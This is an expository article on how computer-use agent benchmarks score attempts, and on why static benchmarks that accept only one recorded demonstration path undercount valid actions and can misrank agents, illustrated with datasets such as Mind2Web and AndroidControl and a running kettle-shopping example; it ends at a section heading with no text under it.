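# Static and interactive benchmarks for computer-use agents: what goes wrong when only one recorded path counts as correct

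## How computer-use agents work and what a benchmark can score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a website, phone or desktop through the same interface a person uses. The user states the task in ordinary words, and a language model picks the clicks, keystrokes and scrolls that should complete it. Because the agent works through the screen, it can in principle operate any software a person can, without a special connection to each program.

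Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. A static benchmark shows the agent recorded screens from a human demonstration and compares the action it proposes on each one with the demonstrator's. An interactive benchmark lets the agent act on a working system and checks the result. Static benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they record only one solution to each task, and most computer tasks have several correct ones.

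Marking rules matter more now that the agents are good. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent models with reported scores between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, an interactive desktop benchmark with a human reference score of 72.4%. The four scores are within eight points of each other, so a marking rule that failed even one in ten correct attempts could change the models' order if it made more errors on some models than on others.

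### The agent loop

Every computer-use agent runs in a loop. Google's developer guide, *Computer Use*, describes four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click. The program carries out the action in a browser or on a device, then sends back a new screenshot, and the model chooses its next action. In Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Computer use tool*, the loop ends when the model replies in text without requesting another action or when the loop reaches a limit set by the developer.

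Besides screenshots, an agent can work from a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields that the browser keeps. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can read this outline and click an element by the tag on its entry, such as `ref_2`, instead of by its position on the screen. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs the same tasks with different views of the page: a screenshot with the outline, a screenshot with numbered labels over the clickable elements, and a screenshot alone.

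An action has a name and, usually, arguments. Typing requires the text, scrolling requires a direction and a distance, and opening an app on a phone requires the app's name. Going back to the previous page requires no arguments. A click requires a target, which in Google's format is a pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The developer's program scales these to the real screen, so a click at (450, 120) on a display of 1,440 by 900 pixels lands on pixel (648, 108). *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an action without coordinates, as a pair of an element on the page and an operation to perform on it.

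An agent also finishes a task by taking an action. The actions in *MyPCBench* (2026) include "done" and "fail", and in the system that Aggarwal and colleagues built, the agent's "completion" action stops the attempt and starts the scoring. The agent therefore has to judge when the task is over, and it can get this wrong.

A step is one round of the loop, with one view of the screen and one action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of screens and actions in an attempt. Some systems allow several actions in a step. Claude, for example, can return a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot in a single turn. *ComponentBench* allows 20 steps per task, but in one of its four set-ups a step can hold up to four actions, so the same limit permits 80 actions there and 20 in the others. Comparing two trajectories step by step therefore requires first defining what counts as a step.

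The program that carries out an agent's actions can also make mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues sent 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse input through a common remote-control set-up, and 11 failed. A request to type `<` produced `>`, and accented letters disappeared. In the agent code for one model, a request to scroll down made the page scroll up. A benchmark that carries out an agent's actions therefore tests this software along with the model.

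### The cheapest blue kettle

A task on a shop's website might be "put the cheapest blue kettle in the basket". A person is recorded doing it in four actions: search for "blue kettle", sort the results by price, open the first result, and add it to the basket. (This example counts the search as one action, although it involves clicking a box, typing and pressing Enter.) The recording is called the reference trajectory, and a static benchmark scores an agent by comparing its actions with it.

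Other shoppers would go about it differently. Some would open the kettle category from the menu. Others would search for "kettle" and then filter by colour. Suppose that a search for "blue kettle" brings up the same products as the colour filter does. The possibilities then form a small graph, with screens as its points and actions as the arrows between them:

| Screen | Action | Next screen | In the recording? |
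|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | Search "blue kettle" | Blue kettles | Yes |
| Home page | Search "kettle" | All kettles | No |
| Home page | Choose "Kettles" in the category menu | All kettles | No |
| All kettles | Filter by colour: blue | Blue kettles | No |
| All kettles | Sort by price | All kettles, cheapest first | No |
| All kettles, cheapest first | Filter by colour: blue | Blue kettles, cheapest first | No |
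| Blue kettles | Sort by price | Blue kettles, cheapest first | Yes |
| Blue kettles, cheapest first | Open the first result | The kettle's own page | Yes |
| The kettle's own page | Add to basket | Basket with the kettle | Yes |

Five routes lead from the home page to the basket. The demonstrator's route takes four actions, and each of the others takes five, because a shopper who starts from all the kettles has to filter and sort, in either order. All five routes end with the same kettle in the basket.

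An action is valid if it makes progress towards the task and the task can still be completed correctly afterwards. The home page in the graph has three valid actions, and the recording contains one of them. Opening the shop's returns policy is harmless but not valid, because it makes no progress towards buying the kettle. Pressing "buy now" on a red kettle is worse, because it places an unwanted order that buying the blue one later would not undo. Validity also depends on where the agent is. If it has opened the returns policy, going back is a valid action, even though the demonstrator never needed to do so.

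### Acting on a recording and acting on a working shop

A researcher can use the recording to test an agent without the shop. A static benchmark (many papers call it "offline") shows the agent the saved home page and asks for an action, which has no effect on the page. The benchmark compares the agent's proposal with the demonstrator's search, then shows the next saved screen, the list of blue kettles. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) reports that static tests of phone agents usually accept only one correct action for each screenshot and count any departure from the recorded "golden path" as a failure. Under this rule, an agent that searches for "kettle" is wrong. It never reaches the list of all kettles, so the test can't show whether it would have filtered by colour next.

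An interactive, or "online", benchmark needs a working environment, such as a shop website. If the agent searches for "kettle", the site shows all the kettles, and the agent has to carry on from that screen. Its earlier choices, including its mistakes, shape everything it sees afterwards.

Interactive benchmarks expose weaknesses that a recording hides. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. This doesn't lower the agent's score on saved screens, because the next screen always shows the result of the demonstrator's successful action. On a working page, an agent that misses the search box and types anyway hasn't run the search, and it needs to notice the mistake.

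Interactive benchmarks require upkeep. Im and colleagues point out that apps change with every update, advertisements and pop-ups come and go, and it is hard to give two agents exactly the same starting conditions. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Actions, intermediate states and outcomes

Aggarwal and colleagues write a computer-use task as a set of four items, (*E*, *s*₀, *p*, *V*). *E* is the environment, such as the shop's website; *s*₀ is its starting state, with an empty basket; *p* is the instruction; and *V* is the verifier, the procedure that does the marking. An attempt produces a trajectory τ and a final state *s*_T, and its score is

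*r* = *V*(τ, *s*_T).

As the formula shows, a benchmark can base its score on the agent's actions, the intermediate states and the final state. Benchmarks differ in which of these they use.

Marking each action gives the most detail. The usual measure is the step success rate, the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the answer key. A developer can use it to see, for example, that an agent reads search pages well but keeps choosing the wrong sorting option. In their survey *OS Agents*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) identify two limits: step-by-step marks are a poor guide to performance over long sequences of actions, and "a given task may have various valid paths". They recommend also evaluating the final result.

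An outcome check is a program that inspects the final state or the agent's final answer, regardless of the route the agent took. The share of tasks that pass is the task success rate. For the kettle, the program could read the basket from the shop's database and test whether it holds exactly one item, the cheapest blue kettle in stock. All five routes pass. But whoever writes the check has to foresee every acceptable ending. If two blue kettles share the lowest price and the check accepts only one of them, a correct attempt can fail, which is a false failure. If the check tests only whether the right kettle is in the basket, an attempt that also added a toaster passes, which is a false pass.

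Some benchmarks also score intermediate states. A checkpoint is an intermediate state or requirement that any successful attempt is expected to meet, such as "the page of the cheapest blue kettle was open". An agent that got this far but forgot to press "add" earns some credit, and the developer learns where it stopped. Choosing checkpoints is difficult because every successful attempt has to meet them. All five routes in the graph satisfy "the list was in order of price", but a shopper could also find the cheapest blue kettle by reading down a short list without sorting it. A checkpoint that requires sorting would mark this shopper wrong, as would a comparison with the recording.

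Static benchmarks can score only the agent's actions. They don't carry those actions out, so there is no final state to inspect, and the screens along the way come from the demonstrator's recording. A benchmark's designers decide how many actions the answer key accepts for each screen, and they could list all three valid actions for the shop's home page if they were willing to do the work.

Whichever of these a benchmark uses, errors can enter its score at several stages. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the output of a pipeline that runs from constructing tasks, through recording and marking each attempt, to publishing the average. An out-of-stock kettle, a missing screenshot or an overly strict check can each be counted in that average as a failure by the agent.

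### How both kinds of test arose

Interactive tests came before static ones. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. They wanted tasks from the real web but needed them to stay the same from one experiment to the next, so they paid volunteers from the internet to write tasks and demonstrate them on real websites. Software stored the traffic between browser and site during these demonstrations, and the stored traffic served as an offline approximation of the site. An agent that strays from the demonstrations may therefore request a page that was never stored.

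The same project produced MiniWoB, a set of small, self-contained web pages with short tasks such as filling in a form. The pages respond to what the agent does, so Hu and colleagues seem wrong to classify MiniWoB as a static benchmark. *AndroidDaily* (2026) more plausibly treats the extended version, MiniWoB++, as a forerunner of today's interactive tests. The pages were simple, though. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task in MiniWoB++, compared with 1,135 elements and 7.3 actions for the real websites in their own collection.

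Real websites and apps are harder to experiment on than toy pages, which can be reloaded as often as necessary, because a researcher can't reset an airline's booking system or undo an order. Researchers could rebuild such sites in simulation, but Deng and colleagues objected that the results are often too simple. Another option was to record interactions with the real sites and apps. MoTIF, a collection of 756 tasks in 125 phone apps, appeared in 2022, and the much larger Mind2Web (for websites) and Android in the Wild (for phones) followed in 2023. According to *OpenComputer* (2026), these collections cover a broad range of interfaces but mainly test whether an agent can predict the next action offline.

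Static benchmarks continued alongside interactive ones. WebArena, with its resettable copies of whole websites, came out in July 2023, a month after Mind2Web, and AndroidWorld brought resettable tasks to phone apps in 2024. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced a new static benchmark, AgentNetBench, on the grounds that interactive tests are expensive, slow and difficult to reproduce over time. AgentNetBench lists several correct actions at each step, whereas earlier static benchmarks typically had only one.

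## How a recorded demonstration becomes an answer key

To turn a recording of someone buying a kettle into a test, benchmark designers have to settle the wording of the task, write the actions down in a fixed notation, and decide how closely an agent's proposed actions must match the recorded ones. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, describes these decisions in detail, and later static benchmarks follow many of them.

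### Recording a task for Mind2Web

Deng and colleagues chose 137 websites popular in the United States and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers first proposed tasks, which had to describe a goal rather than a list of steps. They saw ten sample tasks written by ChatGPT for inspiration but were not allowed to copy them. The researchers screened the proposals, and the workers then demonstrated the accepted tasks for 80 cents each.

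Before recording, a worker explored the site and practised the task. The worker then closed any pop-up windows and solved any CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep automated visitors out), so that they wouldn't reappear, and went back to the home page. During the recording, a click on the page only selected an element, such as a button or a text box. The worker then picked an operation from a menu, and the recording tool carried it out. For actions with real consequences, such as booking an appointment, the menu offered a fake click, which the tool recorded as an ordinary click but never sent to the website.

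The finished data pairs each element with one operation, which is clicking, typing, or choosing an option from a list. Typing and choosing also come with a value, such as the text to type. The recording tool offered hovering and pressing Enter too, but Deng and colleagues converted both into clicks. They stored a copy of the page for every step.

The researchers then checked all 2,411 demonstrations and discarded 61, leaving 2,350. In 187 of these they deleted steps they considered extraneous. In 390, about one in six, they reworded the task to fit the recorded actions. Suppose a worker had proposed "put a blue kettle in the basket" but sorted the results by price before choosing one. The corrected task might be "put the cheapest blue kettle in the basket". This makes the comparison fairer, because the instruction now matches what the demonstrator did. But a shopper can still reach the cheapest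 blue kettle by another route, such as the category menu.

Deng and colleagues set aside 1,009 tasks for training agents and divided the other 1,341 into three test groups. One has 252 new tasks on websites that appear in the training data, another has 177 tasks on new websites, and the third has 912 tasks from two subject areas, information and services, that the training data leaves out.

### Scoring one step of the kettle task

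Mind2Web has four measures. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. Operation F1 compares the words in the agent's operation with the words in the recorded one:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the agent's words that are in the recorded operation and *R* is the share of the recorded words that the agent produced. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are correct. Deng and colleagues work out the step success rate for each task and then average over tasks, so a short task counts as much as a long one. The fourth measure, the task success rate, is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

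In this notation, the kettle demonstration begins with the search box as the element and "type: blue kettle" as the operation. Four agents might respond to the shop's home page as follows:

| Agent's proposal | Element | Operation F1 | Step | Valid action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "blue kettle" in the search box | Correct | 1.0 | Pass | Yes |
| Type "kettle" in the search box | Correct | 0.8 | Fail | Yes |
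| Click "Kettles" in the category menu | Wrong | 0 | Fail | Yes |
| Click "buy now" on a red kettle | Wrong | 0 | Fail | No |

The 0.8 comes from counting the operation's name as a word. The agent produced "type" and "kettle", which are both in the recording, so *P* is 1. It produced two of the recording's three words, so *R* is 2/3. The agents in the last two rows get the same marks, although one is on its way to the right kettle and the other has just ordered the wrong one.

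Operation F1 is a weak measure by itself, because most of the recorded actions are clicks. *Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that answering "click" at every step gives an operation F1 above 80% on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a later version of the benchmark for agents that look at screenshots. The paper leaves the measure out of its main results for this reason. Guessing the element is much harder. In the same paper, a capable language model paired with a rule that always pointed at the centre of the screen had an average step success rate of 0.9%.

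Deng and colleagues call whole-task success, which requires every step to match, "a stringent metric". In the original experiments, the model with the highest step success rate matched 52.0% of steps on the familiar websites but completed 5.2% of the tasks there.

### Supplied history

With each saved page, the benchmark also gives the agent a list of the actions taken so far. In this practice, called supplied history, the listed actions are the demonstrator's, even if the agent proposed different ones. An agent that chose the category menu on the home page therefore finds "blue kettle" already in the search box at the second step, with typing it listed as the previous action.

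Supplying the recorded history at each step keeps the page consistent with the list of earlier actions and prevents one mismatch from spoiling the rest of the test. However, the agent always continues from someone else's correct work, described in that person's or dataset's notation.

The notation used to record earlier actions can affect the score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *GUI-Libra* that Multimodal-Mind2Web lists these actions in a symbolic code unlike anything an agent would see in normal use, and they translated the lists into ordinary language for their own tests. A human demonstration also lacks the written reasoning that many agents produce before acting and can refer back to later.

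In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the history given to an agent affects its score. Wherever an agent's action had matched the recording, they put the agent's own action and reasoning into the history, and they kept the demonstrator's version everywhere else. The saved screens stayed the same. All eight models' step scores, averaged over five static phone benchmarks, rose by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. For some models, a few points of a static score therefore depend on how the history is written.

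### Matching taps and swipes in Android in the Wild

On a web page, a program can look up which element the agent chose. An agent that works from a phone's screenshot gives only a position, and two people who tap the same button rarely touch the same pixel. A benchmark for such agents therefore needs a rule for how close a tap must be to the recorded one to count as correct.

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the largest collection of phone demonstrations, with 715,142 recordings covering 30,378 different instructions. The demonstrators used a mouse and keyboard to operate emulated phones. Under its rules, an agent's action can match the recorded one only if both are of the same type. Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen of each other, or if both fall inside the box around one detected button, icon or piece of text after the program enlarges that box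 to 240% of its size. Two swipes match if they run along the same main axis, vertical or horizontal. Rawles and colleagues state no rule for typing beyond the type of action, so on a literal reading an agent could type "toaster" instead of "blue kettle" and still match.

The partial score of an attempt is the number of matching actions divided by the number of actions in the demonstration. An attempt passes on the complete score only if every action matches. On a phone, the kettle demonstration would have five actions, counting a final "task complete". An agent that opened the category menu on the first screen and then matched the other four actions would get a partial score of 0.8 and fail on the complete score.

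These rules allow a wide margin of error in position. On a screen 15 centimetres tall, 14% of the height is about 2 centimetres, which is often enough to reach the next item in a list. An upward swipe also matches a downward one because both have the same axis, so an agent that scrolls the wrong way can pass.

Developers can also fit an agent to such a rule. Dorka, Marecki and Anwar (2024), in *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant*, point out that an earlier agent, Auto-UI, could swipe in only four directions. This made matching much easier, but the agent could not swipe diagonally or control the length of a swipe, which it might need to do to drag an icon. They kept free-form swipes in their own agent and accepted a somewhat lower benchmark score.

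The same rules are strict wherever more than one action would work. Many Android apps have a back arrow at the top of the screen that often does the same thing as the phone's back button at the bottom, but the two are too far apart to count as a match. Rawles and colleagues give this as an example of why people who watched the agent's attempts usually passed more of them than the complete score did.

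Other benchmarks use different rules for matching typed text, so a step score means little unless the reader knows the rule. Suppose the recording has "blue kettle" and the agent types "kettle". Android in the Wild, as described, accepts this. Mind2Web gives partial credit on operation F1 but fails the step. Qu and colleagues require exactly the same text. Yang and colleagues, in the automatic marking they use to train agents, accept any text with a word-level F1 above 0.5, so "kettle" passes with 0.67.

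### AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web

Two later collections became standard tests for agents that work from screenshots. Multimodal-Mind2Web keeps Mind2Web's measures and three test groups. AndroidControl, published in 2024, has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps, averaging 5.5 steps each, according to the comparison by Qu and colleagues.

AndroidControl supplies high-level instructions, which give the goal of the whole task, and low-level instructions, which describe the next step, such as "click the confirm button". Researchers can score the same agent on the same recorded steps with either kind.

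The highest-scoring model in the tests by Qu and colleagues, UI-TARS-72B-SFT, matched 95.1% of steps with low-level instructions and 79.4% with high-level ones. A low-level instruction leaves almost no choice of route, so most failures there are probably real mistakes or wrong labels. With a high-level instruction, the agent has to plan. Some of the additional failures must come from bad plans and others from good plans that differ from the demonstrator's, but the score counts both as errors.

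### How the demonstrator's habits enter the key

Demonstrators have habits and follow instructions from the researchers, so their choices among the valid routes show the same preferences throughout a collection.

Recorded demonstrations tend to favour the direct route. Mind2Web's workers practised each task before recording it, and the researchers deleted extraneous steps afterwards. Rawles and colleagues told their demonstrators to avoid unrelated taps and unnecessary scrolling. The recordings therefore resemble the work of someone who already knows where everything is. An agent new to a shopping site might reasonably scroll down to look for a colour filter before deciding what to do, but a cleaned recording is unlikely to contain that step.

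Pop-ups are missing for a similar reason. Deng and colleagues left out the steps for dealing with them because those steps could make scoring ambiguous, though they acknowledge that pop-ups are a significant part of the real web. An agent can therefore do well on these pages without showing that it can close a pop-up.

The researchers also had to decide where a task ends. If a Mind2Web task is to find an item, the recording stops at the search results, before anyone clicks on the item. Demonstrators for Android in the Wild ended each attempt by marking the task complete or impossible. If the instruction was to turn off Wi-Fi and it was already off, they marked the task complete. Under these conventions, an agent told to add a kettle to the basket gets the last step wrong if it opens the basket to check before reporting that it has finished.

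Opening an app raises a related problem. HyperTrack, a static benchmark that Qu and colleagues built from Chinese phone apps, has a single action for opening an app, but some agents have no such action and must find the app's icon and tap it. To avoid penalising these agents, Qu and colleagues exclude app-opening steps from their main scores for both HyperTrack and AndroidControl, as earlier researchers had done.

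Qu and colleagues also count a step only if the agent's proposed action exists in both the benchmark's vocabulary and the agent's own. This is fairer to agents with unusual actions, but it means an agent's answers partly determine which steps count. If an agent responded to difficult screens with unsupported actions, those screens would not count toward its score. The researchers limit this effect by reporting results only where at least 95% of the steps are usable.

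In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on recordings of people using business software and other websites, then tested it on Mind2Web without training it on that benchmark's demonstrations. The agent had learned to click a text box before typing in it. In Mind2Web, the correct action is to type immediately, so the click counts as an error.

On familiar websites, the larger version of ScribeAgent matched 51.2% of steps but completed none of the tasks. The best of the original models, which had trained on Mind2Web, matched 52.0% of steps and completed 5.2% of tasks. A habit that causes one mismatch at each text box could explain ScribeAgent's result, because a single mismatch fails the whole task. Shen and colleagues also found that their agent often chose an element nested inside the labelled one, or a different element with the same function, which could be another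 cause.

### Wrong labels

In all these cases the recorded action is correct, but other actions are correct too. The answer key can also contain label errors, such as a tap recorded in the wrong place or under the wrong action type. Yang and colleagues report roughly 20% errors in action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, a large share for a benchmark on which the leading models are within a few points of each other.

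Researchers can correct a wrong label, as Yang and colleagues did in AndroidControl-v2, for which they report results on 398 samples. But a corrected key contains only one action for each step, so an agent that takes another valid route still fails. The two problems probably also affect rankings differently. Scattered label errors should lower most agents' scores by about the same amount, while a consistent habit in the recorded demonstrations favours agents trained on demonstrations with the same habit.

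Label errors also make a match weaker evidence that an action is valid. Yang and colleagues treat a match as reliable evidence and a mismatch as ambiguous, but a match is reliable only if the recorded action is itself valid. When the label is wrong, an agent can pass by repeating the mistake, and an agent trained on data with similar mistakes is more likely to do so.

Wrong labels are hard to separate automatically from unusual but correct choices. When Yang and colleagues prepared training data from several collections, they had a model answer each step ten times and discarded the step if fewer than three answers matched the label. This removes many bad labels, but it can also remove a good one when the model consistently takes a different valid route.

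In a second filter, a larger model read a description of the intended button and drew a box around it on the screenshot. The researchers kept the step only if the recorded tap fell inside the box. Filtering reduced the dataset from about 170,000 steps to 81,000, but the filters discarded any step that looked doubtful, so some of the discarded labels may have been correct.

### Early attempts to loosen the match

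Mind2Web avoids an exact comparison with the labelled element because that would be too strict. The words on a button are often a separate element from the button itself, and clicking either has the same effect. A program therefore finds the nearest clickable element that contains the labelled one, which may be the labelled element itself, and accepts it and everything visible inside its borders. Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the program had chosen a larger element than the labelled one, and concluded that the method worked.

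This helps only with different ways of pressing the same button. Deng and colleagues warn that a task fails as soon as the agent takes an action missing from the recording, "potentially leading to false negatives due to the existence of multiple paths". A false negative here is a valid attempt scored as a failure. They suggested testing agents on live websites, with people helping to evaluate them.

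Shen and colleagues loosened the comparison further. They accepted elements up to two levels inside the labelled one. For agents that choose directly from the whole page, they also accepted any element of the same kind with the same visible text, anywhere on the page. If a shop has a "Kettles" link at both the top and the bottom of the page, either would now count. They also converted an agent's click on a text box into typing before making the comparison.

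The paper reports an average improvement of 8% in task success and element accuracy, but the gains were uneven. When ScribeAgent chose directly from the whole page, its task success rate rose from zero to between 5.5% and 11.8%, depending on the test group and model size, an average gain of about 8 percentage points. Element accuracy rose much more, by 20 to 33 points. In the other set-up, a separate program first ranked the page's elements, and the agent's choice was mapped onto that ranking. There the researchers relaxed only the rule about nested elements, and the scores barely changed.

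Such large gains suggest that the original comparison had rejected many reasonable answers, but some of the improvement may come from false passes. On the shop's results page, every kettle might have its own "Add to basket" button. These buttons have the same type and text, so an agent that added the most expensive kettle would match a demonstrator who added the cheapest. Matching by text works for duplicate links to the same place but not for identical buttons attached to different products.

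Looser matching also doesn't help when the order of steps differs. In Shen and colleagues' example of booking a flight, a traveller can enter the destination first or choose the departure date first, but the recording has only one order. An agent that starts with the other field has chosen an element with a different purpose, and no sensible rule for comparing elements would treat the two as the same.

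### Why researchers still build static tests

Rawles and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy". A phone doesn't normally report whether a task has succeeded, and a person watching an agent in real time has to concentrate throughout and still makes mistakes. A computer, by contrast, can compare two recorded actions almost instantly.

Recordings can also cover a lot of software. Android in the Wild, for example, includes at least 357 apps and websites. A static test can even include the last click of a real booking, and agents tested years apart see identical screens.

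These advantages still matter in 2026. HyperTrack has 16,080 tasks from 674 apps, and the software that Qu and colleagues released with it runs more than 30 models on five static benchmarks. To measure how consistently a model chooses the same action on the same screen, they collected 512 answers to each of 3,438 recorded steps, about 1.8 million answers for every model and setting. On working phones, they would have had to restore the right state before every answer.

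Researchers now also use static keys to train agents. Yang and colleagues reward an agent when its action matches the recording, which lets them train on tens of thousands of steps without running a website or a phone. This can teach the agent to prefer the demonstrator's choices over equally good ones, so they reduce the penalty for actions that don't match, especially on steps where the agent seldom chooses the recorded action.

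## Why a task has many correct paths, and what scoring only one does to the numbers

Single-path scoring gives no credit for a valid action that differs from the reference trajectory. How much this distorts the results depends on how often agents take correct paths other than the demonstrator's, and on whether some agents do so more than others.

### Where the other paths come from

Many tasks include steps whose order makes no difference. Suppose a shopper wants to filter a list of kettles by colour, brand and capacity. The shopper can apply the three filters in six different orders, all of which produce the same list, but the recording contains only one of them. An agent that picks a filter at random has a one-in-three chance of matching the demonstrator's first choice. The static test then shows the demonstrator's next screen, which has two filters left to apply, so the chance of a match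 rises to one in two. At the third step only one filter is left, so a match is certain. On average the agent matches 61% of these steps, and it matches all three in only one attempt out of six, even though every choice it makes is correct.

A screen may also have two controls that do the same thing. *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (2023) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on Android in the Wild. It shows a screen with two Google Play logos, where the answer key accepts only one. *AMEX* (2024), which introduced another collection of phone recordings, describes a similar case from the same benchmark. The task asked for the capital of Spain. The agent and the demonstrator tapped different elements, and human reviewers accepted both.

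Other paths go through different screens. Im and colleagues give the example of booking a flight, where a traveller can tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or open an "Explore Trips" shortcut. In a case from *GPT-4V in Wonderland*, the demonstrator scrolled to find the phone's settings, while GPT-4V searched for them.

Sometimes even the type of action differs. *CoCo-Agent* (2024) points out that after typing a query into a search engine, a person can get results by pressing Enter, tapping the magnifying-glass icon or tapping a suggested query. Android in the Wild treats pressing Enter and tapping as separate action types, so under its matching rule one doesn't count as a match for the other.

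People also take wrong turns and correct them. A shopper who opens the returns policy, goes back and then buys the right kettle has still done the task. Unlike Rawles and colleagues, the *AMEX* researchers let their demonstrators make mistakes, because agents trained on earlier collections had trouble getting back to a previous page. As a result, the new recordings contain more presses of the back button. Such recordings are useful for training, but a benchmark that used one as its answer key would mark the direct route as an error because it leaves out the demonstrator's wrong turn.

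Even on short tasks with the same instructions, people can take different paths. For *ComponentBench*, two more people recorded 278 tasks that a first annotator had already demonstrated. Excluding tasks that required only hovering, each of them matched the first annotator's step count on between 71% and 84% of the tasks. All three did every task twice and kept the shorter successful recording, which should make their paths more alike than in ordinary use. Recordings of equal length can also contain different actions, so the share of identical paths may be lower.

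### Matching actions and valid actions

At any step, let *m* be the chance that the agent's action matches the demonstrator's, and let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that its action is valid but doesn't match. If the recorded action is itself valid, then

chance of a valid action = *m* + η,

and the chance of a mistake is 1 − *m* − η. A static test with one answer per step measures *m*. It can't measure η, because it gives those actions the same zero as it gives mistakes.

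To estimate η, someone has to check the mismatches. *CoCo-Agent* does this for the first 500 steps of one part of Android in the Wild, where its agent's action differed from the label on 118 steps. The researchers compared each of these actions with the goal, the previous action, the current screen and the next screen. They judged that 54 contradicted the recorded attempt and 64 were consistent with the goal. This makes *m* 76.4% and η at most 12.8%, so more than half of the agent's apparent errors may have been valid actions. η could be lower because an action can be consistent with a goal without making progress towards it, and because the researchers were judging their own agent.

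Of the 64 acceptable actions, 25 would have led to a screen similar to the demonstrator's next one. The other 39 would probably have led to screens that aren't in the recording, which makes it harder to predict from the recording how the attempt would have continued.

Having many valid actions doesn't by itself make η large. Im and colleagues, who count 2.95 valid actions per step on average, put the chance of wrongly penalising a valid action at up to 66%. That figure assumes an agent is equally likely to choose any valid action, but people and agents often prefer the same ones. In the *CoCo-Agent* sample, at most 64 of the 446 acceptable actions, or 14%, differed from the label. That agent had trained on demonstrations from the same collection, so it could learn the demonstrators' habits. An agent without such training probably has a larger η. GPT-4V, which had seen no demonstrations, tended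 to click something on every screen, even where people would scroll. Some of those clicks were mistakes, but others were valid.

*AMEX* reports a wider gap for attempts on which its agent scored badly. The agent matched about 66% of the labels in these attempts, compared with 78.7% in the whole test set. After removing repeated screens, human reviewers judged 86.4% of the agent's actions correct, but only 81.3% of the labels. In a random sample of the remaining attempts, they judged 94.0% of the actions and 93.4% of the labels correct. The 20-point gap between 66% and 86.4% isn't a clean estimate of η, because the reviewers had removed some steps, some labels were wrong, and the attempts were chosen for their low scores. Still, faults in the answer key seem to explain much of the agent's poor result on these attempts.

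Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of AndroidControl has ambiguous instructions, missing valid actions or wrong labels. They first changed the scoring rule to accept any tap inside the target's box. Then they collected the tasks that three strong agents had all failed. A language model reviewed these failures and proposed new instructions or labels, and people checked a large random sample of its proposals. The score of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the three agents, rose by 15 points to 76.5%.

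This rise overstates the effect of missing paths. Some of it comes from the more lenient rule for taps and some from corrected mistakes in the labels. The selection of tasks also favours the three agents. Qwen3-VL-235B had failed every task in the review, so corrections could raise its score but not lower it. The review left out any task that one of the three had passed by matching a wrong label. The reviewing model's input also included the three agents' actions, which may have influenced the labels it proposed.

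### From single steps to whole tasks

A modest η at each step can produce a large error over a whole task, because success on a static task requires every step to match. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake and matches the demonstrator at 80% of steps, so *m* = 0.8 and η = 0.2. If the steps are independent, meaning that a match at one step doesn't change the chance of a match at the next, the agent's static success rate on eight-step tasks is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, even though its true success rate is 100%.

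For agents that do make mistakes, suppose that a single invalid action ruins the attempt. Over *H* independent steps, the static task success rate is *m*ᴴ and the true rate is (*m* + η)ᴴ. These formulas can put two agents in opposite orders:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the recording (*m*) | 60% | 75% |
| Valid but different (η) | 35% | 5% |
| Mistakes | 5% | 20% |
| Static task success over eight steps | 0.60⁸ ≈ 1.7% | 0.75⁸ ≈ 10% |
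| True task success over eight steps | 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% | 0.80⁸ ≈ 17% |

B scores higher than A on the static test, both on steps and on whole tasks, but A actually completes about four times as many tasks. A developer who chose by static score would pick B, which makes four times as many mistakes.

Ranking agents by *m* gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of a valid action if η is the same for every agent, because the two measures then differ by a constant. The order is also the same if every agent matches the recording on the same fraction of its valid actions. It reverses when the agent with the lower *m* leads in η by more than it trails in *m*. In the table, A trails by 15 points in *m* and leads by 30 points in η, so the order reverses.

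Agents with similar training may have similar values of η, so a static test can be a reasonable way to compare successive versions of one agent. It is more likely to rank agents wrongly when one has trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations and another has learned different habits elsewhere, as ScribeAgent did when it learned to click a text box before typing. When two agents are only two points apart, a three-point difference in η is also enough to put them in the wrong order.

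Real task scores fall less steeply than the formula for independent steps predicts. Deng and colleagues measured a 52.0% step success rate on Mind2Web, where tasks average 7.3 actions. If steps were independent, the success rate for a task of that length would be about 0.8%, but the actual task success rate was 5.2%. One likely reason is that tasks vary in length and difficulty, and most successes come from the short, easy ones. Suppose an agent matches 80% of steps on half of its eight-step tasks and 40% on the other half. Its average is 60%, the same as A's, but its static task success rate is about 8% instead of 1.7%.

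The whole-task percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The single-step reversal, in which B matches more recorded actions than A but A takes more valid ones, holds without assuming independence.

### Mistakes that have no consequences

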